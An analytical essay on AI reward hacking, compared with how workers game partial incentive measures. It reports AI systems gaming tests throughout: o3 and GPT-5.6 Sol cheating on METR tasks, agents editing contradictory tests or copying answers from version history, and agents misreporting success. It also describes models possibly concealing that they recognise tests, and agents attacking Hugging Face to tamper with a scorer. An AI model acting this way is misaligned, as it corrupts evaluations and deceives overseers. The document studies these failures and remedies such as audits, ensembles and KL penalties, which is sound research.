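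METR found that how often o3 reward hacked depended on the task. It did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder.

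METR probably missed some cases of score gaming. It looked for them in two ways, by reading runs with suspiciously high scores and by having another model flag runs for people to review. On a set of runs by an older model, the first method found three cases and the second found four, including two that the first had also found. If the two methods worked independently, a standard estimate of the true number would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR found. The true number may be higher, though, because both methods could easily miss a failed or subtle attempt.

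METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and it knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. People have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally sees that too. Unlike those people, o3 gained nothing from a high score, because METR's tests don't feed back into its training. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat when training rewarded cheating, then did the same on similar tasks. That is plausible, but METR assumes its tests resemble the ones OpenAI trains on.

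Models don't do this only because they misunderstand what the user wants. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip task fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. Warnings didn't help much either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints METR's results for one task, which METR ran 20 times with each prompt. Without a warning, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. It did so just as often when told "Please do not cheat", and in 95% of runs when asked to use methods the designer likely intended. The increase was three runs out of 20, so it may well be chance.

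### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, counted cheating without reading every run. They altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 isn't prime. The prompt tells the agent to follow the instructions over the tests and not to edit the tests. An honest agent should therefore fail, and the share of tasks that an agent passes is its cheating rate.

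Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software. When the researchers changed one expected result in the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks. When they instead kept the original check and added a contradictory one, it passed 54%. On short, self-contained problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used other tricks, such as writing code that counts how often a function has run and gives a different answer the second time.

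Prompt wording mattered far more than in METR's trial. On short problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% to 1% depending on the prompt, and was lowest when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. That prompt may have worked because it gave GPT-5 something else to do, whereas METR's warnings mostly told o3 what not to do. But the same prompt only lowered o3's rate to 33%, and on SWE-bench, strict wording only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end a run by reporting a faulty task cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

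*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks. Four Claude models, including Opus 4.8, cheated on 28% to 30% of the tasks, and the stronger Fable 5 cheated on 18%. The researchers then gave each model notes it had written during ten maintenance sessions in which updating the test was legitimate, because the software was correct and the test was out of date. With these notes, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the tasks, up from 29%, while Fable 5's rate barely changed.

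An agent with a note that tests should follow the code may mistake a test for another outdated one and edit it. This edit counts as cheating on this benchmark, even though the earlier sessions rewarded only proper repairs. A high cheating rate can therefore come from a misapplied habit as well as from training on scores.

Some of the altered tests are also defective. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 66 of 348 with contradictory checks, because the alteration had broken the test file. Some of the files wouldn't compile. Liang and colleagues used 348 tasks with contradictory checks, so their figures probably include the broken ones. The direction of any bias is unclear, because tests that can't run are harder to pass but also give an agent a good reason to edit them.

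### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated runs with cheating.

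| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a model tries ten 40-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three of six) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten runs can therefore put its time horizon below, at or above 40 hours.

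Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often the model does the work as asked, but it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it gets stuck. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

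METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of the best existing models, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### Errors in both directions

Ordinary benchmarks report only whether an agent passed. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI used language models to judge whether agents had passed legitimately in 3,810 passing runs. A run counted as a violation only if there was evidence of a specific trick, of intent, and of an actual or intended effect on the score. The table shows results for SWE-Bench Pro, another set of coding tasks. In the table, a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt on it broke the rules.

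| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Agents often found the reference solution in the software's version history, which the benchmark had left accessible. The sharp fall in cheating among the newest models is harder to interpret. If a model stops cheating on a task it can't solve, it fails, and the task drops out of the comparison. Luo and colleagues checked this for Fable 5 by looking only at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Fable 5's cheating rate on those tasks was still 67%, so the selection of tasks explains little of the fall. A more serious problem is that the models didn't all have the same access to the internet and version history, so the newest ones might have cheated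 less partly because they had less opportunity.

If GPT-6 Astra's 96 passes came from the same 104 tasks, at least 63 of them were on tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. A stronger model, at least, could therefore do many of those tasks honestly, which is a reason to doubt that models cheat only when they cannot do the work.

The language-model judges' verdicts seem reasonable but have had little testing. Two of the researchers classified 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31 when separating violations from other unearned passes. The judges gave the same verdict on all 31. The eight on which the researchers disagreed are presumably the difficult ones.

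Other audits have found agents looking up answers. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models must rebuild existing programs from scratch. The paper reports that when models had internet access but were told not to cheat, language-model judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because they had looked up the source code. According to Rogero, the coding-tool company Cursor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro.

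Tests can also fail agents that did the work correctly. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks with many failures, but those roughly 82 tasks alone make up 16% of it.

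An agent that follows the instructions loses points on these faulty tests, while one that has memorized the expected solution can still pass, so the faulty tests don't simply cancel out the unearned passes. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If a developer used such tests as a reward, training would favour memorizing or gaming over correct work. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

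### Which cases become public

Published examples aren't a random sample of what models do. METR wrote mainly about o3 because it had many examples of o3 cheating. METR's figures range from 0.7% for o3 on HCAST to about 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, a result Rogero cites. Neither figure measures how often a model cheats in general. Many cases go undetected. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of offensive cybersecurity tasks, points out that cheating goes unseen unless evaluators read the transcripts and report it alongside pass rates.

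There is less evidence from ordinary use. Rogero describes a study by the research group Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that misrepresented their success or weakened checks on their work. The study found high rates of both, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as flagrant or highly consequential. An agent that overstates its success may just be mistaken, so not all of this is score gaming.

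Evaluators often depend on developers for information. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. Developers' own accounts are also a poor basis for comparing developers, because one that searches hard for misconduct will have more to report.

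METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and concealment by the model, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have recognized tests less often, or recognized them without mentioning it.

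METR would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That concern applies to GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate of zero on SWE-Bench Pro. However, copying an answer from version history is fairly hard to hide, because the agent normally leaves a command in the log.

### Tracing behaviour to a reward

In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins, a habit OpenAI was able to trace. According to Rogero, OpenAI attributed it to a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, which spread the habit. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, and a developer can compare a reward model's scores for similar answers with and without them.

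Cheating on coding tasks takes many forms, and many training tasks could have rewarded it. Comparing models does little to show which ones did. Rogero finds conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more, and *Every Model Cheats* found no systematic relationship. Britain's AI Security Institute thinks that training techniques substantially shape cheating, according to The Decoder, but outsiders rarely know enough about those techniques to say which ones matter. In a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described by Rogero, o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training went on. This makes training a likely source of the behaviour, but it does not show which reward was responsible.

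In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research analysed the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. This finding relies on reasons the agents wrote as they worked. The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it couldn't establish which training rewards, if any, had encouraged the attack.

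METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

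## Experiments on audits and other remedies

An employer whose pay scheme distorts effort can weaken the incentive or measure more of the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, weak incentives work better when important work can't be measured at all. Most remedies researchers have tested, on people and on AI models, are meant to measure more of the work without checking all of it.

### Catching false claims in a call centre

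Employees who are paid more for successful telephone calls can report successes that never happened. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied how often a call-centre company caught these false reports and observed how its employees responded. This tested the "rational cheater" model, in which employees cheat whenever they expect to gain by it.

Suppose a false claim earns a worker $2 if nobody checks it and costs her $8 if somebody does. If the company checks a quarter of claims, she loses 50 cents on average by lying (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 8). If it checks a tenth, she gains $1 (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8). A rational cheater would start lying once the audit rate fell below 20%.

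A significant fraction of the employees behaved as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't respond when the rate of checking changed. Whether employees responded was related to how they felt the employer treated them in general. Those who didn't respond weren't necessarily honest, since someone who lies at every opportunity wouldn't respond either.

The experiment varied the checking but not the employees' attitudes, and people who felt badly treated may have differed in other ways too, so it doesn't show that treating employees better would reduce cheating. The unexpected bonus in the call centre that Flory and colleagues studied is better evidence for that, because the researchers decided who got it.

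Checks of this kind make an existing measure more accurate but don't make it cover more of the work. A caller who bullies somebody into a genuine yes still passes the check. The employer also pays to check people who would have told the truth anyway.

### Measuring each employee's sales

Branch managers at a German retail bank divided a bonus pool among their staff by judgement, because they had no systematic record of what each person sold. In *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Manthei and Sliwka (2018) analysed an experiment in which the bank showed some managers how much profit each employee had brought in. The bank told these managers to set individual targets and to share out the bonus according to the results. The experiment ran from July to December 2003 in 23 of the bank's more than 250 branches, chosen at random from groups with similar size, profit and growth.

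In Manthei and Sliwka's model, judgement alone might distort effort because a manager has limited time to watch her staff and learns most about their total contribution by watching the most profitable products. Suppose she has four hours for each employee, loans are worth twice as much as investment products, and an hour of watching gives a signal whose error is as large as the natural variation in results. In the model, she spends three hours on loans and one on investments, so her assessment reflects 75% of any extra effort on loans but only 50% of extra effort on investments. If she has twice as many employees, and so two hours for each, the figures fall to about 63% and 25%.

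Accurate sales records raise all these figures to 100%. They should therefore help most with minor products and in large branches, and that is roughly what happened. Total profit rose by about 2%, though the margin of error runs from near zero to 4%. Profit from loans, which made up over 90% of the total, hardly changed. Profit from investment products rose by about 20% (converted from the logarithms that Manthei and Sliwka report). Profit from savings plans rose by about half, but that estimate is very imprecise, and much of the rise came from a rush of sales after the government proposed to abolish a subsidy. In the largest fifth of branches, total profit rose by about 5%.

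In branches with six or fewer full-time staff, profit from loans fell by 2.7%, profit from investment products rose by about 32%, and total profit didn't change significantly. Employees there sold all products, so spending more time on investments left them less time for loans. In larger branches, where people tended to specialize, profit from loans didn't fall. This difference fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for splitting jobs.

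Manthei and Sliwka infer that employees also delayed sales until they would count under the new measure. The bank announced the change two months in advance, and staff in the chosen branches promptly arranged about 11% more customer appointments, but profit rose significantly only when managers began to see individual results. Since profit didn't fall during those two months, employees seem to have held back sales beyond their usual level, and some of the later gain may have come from those delayed sales.

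The bank widened its measure as the theory recommends, and the new data cost it little. But it had to negotiate with its works council, an elected body of employees that has a say over monitoring in German firms. The profit figures also didn't cover employees' administrative work at the counter. Because the bank also told managers to set individual targets and tie the bonus to results, the experiment can't separate the effect of better information from the effect of using it more strictly.

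### Leaving the weights uncertain

Workers may know better than their employer which of two tasks is easier, even when the employer can measure both. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) argue in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* that the employer can sometimes do better by hiding how much each task will count.

Suppose a worker has ten units of effort to divide between tasks A and B, and the employer needs some of each. If the employer pays £6 per unit for both, she earns £60 however she divides her effort, so she puts all of it into the task she finds easier. The employer could pay more for the task she finds harder, but it doesn't know which one that is. Asking her to choose between two contracts doesn't help, because she'll pick the one that pays more for the task she prefers.

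Now suppose the employer will toss a coin after she has finished. If it lands heads, the employer pays £10 per unit for A and £2 for B, and if it lands tails, the reverse. If she works only on A, she gets £100 or £20. If she splits her effort evenly, she gets £60 either way. Both choices pay the same on average, so a worker who dislikes risk will move towards an even split unless she strongly prefers one task.

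Ederer and colleagues show that the coin toss is more likely to beat open rules when

- workers have only a weak preference between the tasks,
- they dislike risk considerably,
- the employer gets much more value from the two tasks together than from either alone, and
- errors in measuring the tasks are small or move closely together.

Some open contract is better than an opaque one if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, or if the worker cares too little about risk to do both tasks. The drawback of an opaque contract is that it makes pay uncertain. A worker who does six units of A and four of B earns either £68 or £52, and the employer has to pay her more on average to accept that risk.

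In 1830, Jeremy Bentham defended unpredictable civil service examinations because candidates would have to study everything. More recently, *U.S. News* published the weights in its ranking of American law schools, and some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their median test score. Such cases show that people game open rules, but they don't show that hidden weights would have produced better schools. The work by Ederer and colleagues is theoretical and doesn't test this experimentally.

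Hidden weights also don't encourage work that nobody measures, so the clock worker would still neglect care. Vagueness alone may not balance effort across tasks. The bank's employees didn't know exactly how their managers would judge them, but if Manthei and Sliwka are right, the employees could guess that managers would focus mostly on loans.

### Audits during training

An audit of a language model replaces the proxy reward with a better measure for some of its responses. Wang and colleagues tested this with their Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, repeating the 600-step training run under different rules. Most responses earned the proxy reward as usual. A randomly chosen share p earned this instead:

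$$\text{audited reward} = \text{gold reward} - F \times \max(0,\ \text{rent} - \tau)$$

Rent is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, as before. F is the size of the fine, and τ is a tolerance set so that about 90% of responses from before training would not be fined.

Suppose a response has a proxy reward of 2.5 and a gold reward of 1.5, so its rent is 1, and the tolerance is 0.4. Without an audit, the response receives 2.5. With an audit, the fine is multiplied by the 0.6 of rent above the tolerance and subtracted from the gold reward. The response then receives 1.5 − 5 × 0.6 = −1.5 with a fine of 5, and 1.5 − 50 × 0.6 = −28.5 with a fine of 50.

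The researchers kept p × F equal to 1, so a response with a given rent faced the same expected fine whether audits were frequent with small fines or rare with large ones. In economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, these combinations deter equally well, so an employer would prefer rare audits with large fines because they cost less.

The gold reward was no longer a neutral test because some of the training now used it. Wang and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the two Gemma judges. The judges compared each final policy's answers to 300 prompts with the answers given before training. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judges preferred the new answer.

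| Training rule | Share audited | Fine (F) | Win rate | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | none | 0.666 | 1.67 |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 1.72 |
| Intermediate audits | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 1.71 |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 1.90 |
| Audits without a fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 1.73 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 1.67 |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | 2.24 |
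| Length penalty | 0% | none | 0.604 | 1.27 |
| Lower of two proxy scores | 0% | none | 0.614 | 1.78 |

With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). The audit rate ranged only from 2% to 20%, and nearly all the improvement came between 2% and 5%.

Rare, severe audits cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20, but the judges showed little preference for the resulting answers over those from a policy trained without audits. The gold reward barely changed, so the index fell mainly because the policy collected less proxy reward.

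#### Why severe fines worked badly

Part of the explanation is that the training algorithm compares each response with the average of the other seven responses to the same prompt. In the example above, if the other seven each earn 2.5, a fine of 50 puts the audited response 31 points below their average, while a fine of 5 puts it 4 points below. The severe fine also lowers the average against which the algorithm judges the other seven, so each of them comes out about 4.4 points above average, even if it has as much rent as the one that was caught.

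Very few responses carry these signals. A training step has 512 responses, so a 2% audit checks about ten of them, and at the start of training only about one of those ten would exceed the tolerance. A 20% audit would fine about ten responses, each with a much smaller effect. In the actual runs, the most negative signal was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 with none. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to these extremes, which seems right. The result may therefore depend on their algorithm, because they didn't divide the signals by the spread of rewards for each prompt, a common adjustment that would have shrunk the extremes.

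Frequent audits have another advantage, unrelated to the certainty of punishment. Every audit replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward, even if no fine follows. In the example, this replacement alone lowers the response's reward by 1 point. The average reduction is 0.2 points when 20% of responses are audited and 0.02 points when 2% are, in addition to an expected fine of 0.6 points in both cases.

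The researchers tried to separate the two effects by auditing 5% of responses without fines. This raised the win rate by only 0.014, compared with 0.043 when they added the fine, so they credit most of the improvement to deterrence. That is reasonable at 5%, but they didn't repeat the test at 20%. Linear interpolation between the results for 5% audits without fines and for gold reward on every response gives a win rate of about 0.69 at 20%. Audits without fines would then account for roughly half of the gain from frequent audits with mild fines. The experiment is therefore better evidence for frequent auditing than for a general principle that certainty deters better than severity.

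Audits apply the theory's remedy, a wider measure, to only a sample of the work. Safelite got a similar check almost free when customers brought back leaking windshields. In the training runs, the auditors were the two gold reward models, which also cost little. If a developer needed human experts instead, at ten minutes per response, auditing 5% of the roughly 307,000 responses in one run would take about 2,560 hours. The policy would also still learn any mistakes the auditors shared with the proxy.

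#### Random or targeted

Auditors could save money by checking only suspicious work. Under the targeted rule, Wang and colleagues audited a response whenever the Qwen proxy gave it a much higher score than the Llama proxy did. They set the threshold so that it would select 5% of responses produced before training.

Targeted audits gave the highest win rate of any method except using the gold reward throughout. They also covered more responses than planned, with the audit rate rising to 8.2% because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.0026 under the targeted rule and by 0.0028 under random audits of 5% of responses. The researchers therefore call random audits just as efficient.

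That comparison favours the smaller programme, because each further audit adds less. With random audits of 20%, the gain per thousand was about 0.0008. Interpolating between random audits at 5% and 20% gives a win rate of about 0.71 at 8.2%, against 0.731 for targeted audits. Targeting may therefore be better for the same money, but the runs don't establish this. Its lead over random audits of 5% was 0.023, with an interval that includes zero (−0.010 to 0.053). It is also unclear why the judges preferred the targeted policy, since its gold reward was no higher than without audits.

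Random audits have a predictable cost and need no second proxy. They also follow no rule that a policy could learn. Under the targeted audit, slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, which is weak evidence that the policy was learning to avoid the audit.

### Penalizing length

Developers often try to fix the proxy without a better measure. Because training makes answers longer, the obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for length. Wang and colleagues set this penalty in 150-step trial runs so that answers stayed about as long as before training. Over 600 steps, however, answers shrank by about a third, to 152 tokens. The win rate fell to 0.604, well below the 0.666 without any remedy, and the gold reward fell too.

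The length penalty is like a client who pays by the page paying less for each extra page. This discourages filler and substance equally, because the client still can't tell them apart. Longer answers from this policy had slightly higher gold reward on average, so the penalty probably removed useful text. The capture index also rose from 0.41 to 0.60, so a smaller share of the remaining proxy gain was real.

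Corrections for length can still work. This penalty was too strong for a run of that duration, and the method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which adjusts the reward for length differently, kept its gains in quality. But a developer has to know what a good answer to the prompt looks like before deciding how short it should be. Lamparth and colleagues found a loss of accuracy after penalizing length, which is another reason to check more than the word count.

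### Combining several proxies

Because a single proxy can give a high score to a poor output, a developer might train several and trust a high score only when all of them give one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five proxies in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. All five were trained on the same preference data, but each had different random starting settings and received the data in a different order.

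Suppose the five proxies score response A at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and response B at 5, 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. B has the higher average, 2.3, but only because one proxy likes it so much. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine such scores:

- The mean prefers B.
- The minimum prefers A, by 2 to 1.5.
- The mean minus a penalty for disagreement also prefers A. With half the variance as the penalty, B gets 2.3 − 0.93, or about 1.4, while A keeps its 2.

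"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" followed the method of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. Some of its experiments reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. With best-of-n, the ensembles raised final gold reward by about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were accurate and by about 75% when they were noisy. Using the ensemble's minimum score, or penalizing disagreement among its members, led to no overoptimization even at 12,500 draws, but using the plain mean still led to some when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

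By contrast, when Wang and colleagues rewarded the lower of the Qwen and Llama proxies' scores, the win rate fell to 0.614. Answers grew to 728 tokens, compared with 424 tokens without a remedy.

The studies disagree less than these results suggest, because Coste and colleagues' main results are measured in gold reward. Wang and colleagues' ensemble also raised gold reward, from 1.67 to 1.78, and the capture index fell to 0.22, but the judges preferred the answers produced by training on a single proxy. The judges may have disliked the extra length of the ensemble's answers, or the gold reward scores may not have reflected a flaw in those long answers. Wang and colleagues ran the ensemble only twice, and the win rates of the two runs differed a good deal.

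The experiments also differed in how much an ensemble could help. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, single proxies led to a clear fall in gold reward, which an ensemble could prevent. In the newer runs, gold reward had only levelled off, so there was less damage to prevent. Two proxies also protect less than five against an error in one of them, although proxies from different model families may make more varied errors than five copies of the same model.

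In the theory's terms, an ensemble measures more of the work only if its members detect different things. Neither the Qwen nor the Llama proxy reliably rewarded true answers over false ones, and taking the lower of their two scores can't correct for that. An ensemble requires a moderate amount of extra compute, because a developer has to train each proxy and run all of them on every response, but Coste and colleagues point out that this takes less compute than pretraining one much larger reward model.

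### What a KL penalty buys

A KL penalty weakens the incentive instead. If training could find the policy that maximizes average score minus β times the KL divergence, each response would have a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{init}}(\text{response}) \times e^{\,\text{score}/\beta}$$

Doubling β has the same effect as halving every score, much as an employer might halve a piece rate. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and one scores a point higher. A model trained to the penalized optimum produces the higher-scoring response 88% of the time with β = 0.5 and 73% of the time with β = 1.

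The formula doesn't depend on why a response scored higher, so the penalty holds back a correct calculation as much as padding that earns the same extra point. The penalty also keeps the policy close to any bad habits it began with. The Qwen policy usually invented details about nonexistent things even before training, and staying near that starting point wouldn't have stopped this.

Coste and colleagues found that, with noisy labels and a single proxy, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and that weight significantly lowered the final gold reward. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. This fits the finding of Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acts much like stopping training early. The penalty can prevent a fall in quality, but it doesn't make the proxy a more accurate measure of quality.

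The penalty needs no audits, no second proxy and no idea of what is wrong with the first one, so it is useful against faults that nobody has found yet. Its weight is harder to choose, because too high a weight prevents real improvements and too low a weight allows the fall. Coste and colleagues used the gold reward to choose the best weight for each method, so a developer who wants to do the same still needs a better measure of the answers than the proxy.

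## Where people and trained models respond differently

A worker whose employer cuts her piece rate can complain, slow down or look for another job, but a model cannot do any of these when a developer raises its KL penalty.

We can mostly only infer whether such differences change how people and models respond to a partial measure, because hardly any studies have given both the same incentive task. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) comes close. The researchers paid 110 people £0.75 each to make 100 choices that earned points, and more points meant a better chance of a £0.50 bonus. Language models faced the same kind of choices and shared some human biases but learned differently. But the points covered the whole task, so the study can't show whether people or models would neglect unmeasured work.

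In a closer test, researchers would pay people for each questionnaire they enter, as in the Shenzhen experiment, train a model with the same count as its reward, and check both for errors. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so most comparisons are between an experiment on people and a quite different one on models.

### Promising a model money

In Fujian, a letter about a bonus raised workers' output the same day. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested whether a similar promise affects language models. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding three numbers, solving a small sudoku and counting the zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times. The models got 68.6% right when the prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no bonus.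 Telling the models they were human participants made no difference either.

Each condition had 3,680 answers, so an effect of more than two or three percentage points would probably have shown up. Some of the paper's p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages are clear enough without them. The models couldn't improve at addition because they were always right, but they solved only a quarter of the sudoku puzzles, so they had plenty of room to improve there.

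Many of the models that Belotti and colleagues tested can write more or fewer steps of reasoning before they answer. The researchers' conclusion that a model always exerts maximum effort because its architecture fixes the amount of computation is therefore too strong. They had already set the adjustable models to "high", which left those models less scope to try harder.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, show that models can produce better work on request. They first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In the main test, the prompt said the sponsor would fund a particular outcome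 if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing these promises.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranked high | Winning funds an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
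| Winning funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The models' stated preferences were consistent, but rewards based on them didn't improve the models' work. The plea did, though some of the improvement may just reflect the judges' tendency to prefer longer entries. The plea added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to an incident report.

Asking a model whether an incentive motivates it can't replace testing how the incentive affects its performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a promise of money raised the small model Mistral 7B's rating of its own motivation from 81 to 85, but its performance got slightly worse.

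In experiments, a bonus described in a prompt did not affect models the way a wage affects workers, at least for the models and tasks tested. The reward used in training is a closer counterpart of pay, and it changes the model's parameters whether or not any prompt mentions it.

In a trained model, the change in behavior can also outlast the reward. OpenAI's o3 cheated in METR's tests, where a high score brought no reward. In Fujian, by contrast, the bonus had no visible effect on workers' output after the day they worked under it. But one day is a short time to form a habit, and someone paid piece rates for years might keep hurrying after the piece rates end.

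A worker can also turn a job down, so an employer has to compensate her for uncertain pay. A developer doesn't have to compensate a model, so the multitask theory gives no reason to weaken the model's incentive when the score is noisy. This is an inference, and noise can still do harm in other ways. In the audit experiments, for example, rare, severe fines made the training signal erratic.

Wang and colleagues describe a worker's unearned pay as mostly a transfer, meaning that money changes hands without destroying anything of value. For example, a call-centre worker who invents a successful call gains what her employer loses. When a model pads an answer to earn more reward, nobody gains anything to offset the wasted computing and the reader's time.

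### Tiredness and distance

Working faster tires a worker and leaves her less time to work carefully. Belotti and colleagues point out that models show no fatigue, but this follows from the study's design, since the model started afresh with each request. A policy in training is limited by its capacity and, when developers use a KL penalty, by its distance from the starting point.

That distance can produce a multitask problem without any tiredness. Suppose that in the starting policy's answers, length and accuracy each vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, and that ρ is the correlation between them. Training rewards only length, at a rate of a per unit, with a KL penalty of weight 1. Let x be the change in average length and y the change in average accuracy. The smallest KL divergence that achieves both changes is

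$$D_{KL} = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - 2\rho xy}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

Apart from the constant factor 1 − ρ², this is the clock worker's cost of effort with −ρ in place of k. If training finds the best policy, the solution is

$$x = a, \qquad y = \rho a$$

If length and accuracy were initially uncorrelated, accuracy doesn't change. If longer answers tended to be less accurate, with ρ = −0.5, a reward of 2 raises length by two standard deviations and lowers accuracy by one. The correlation between two qualities in a policy's earlier answers plays the same role as k does for a worker, where k depends on her body and her job. This calculation assumes an idealized case, and real reward models and training runs are less tidy.

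Quality fell in the Fujian factories but levelled off in the 2026 training runs. This might be because workers have a shift of fixed length, whereas a policy can add headings to an answer without making the rest of it worse.

But much of the apparent contrast comes from measuring different things. The defect rate in Fujian measures only the neglected part of the work, while gold reward scores the whole answer. The factory measure closest to gold reward is output net of defects, which rose. In the training runs, the closest equivalent of the defect rate is accuracy on factual questions, which fell. So in both settings overall performance held up while something the incentive didn't reward got worse.

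Gold reward can fall without tiredness, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Workers' fixed amount of time may explain why quality suffers in a factory, but no experiment has shown that the lack of such a limit protects a model.

### Choosing people and choosing answers

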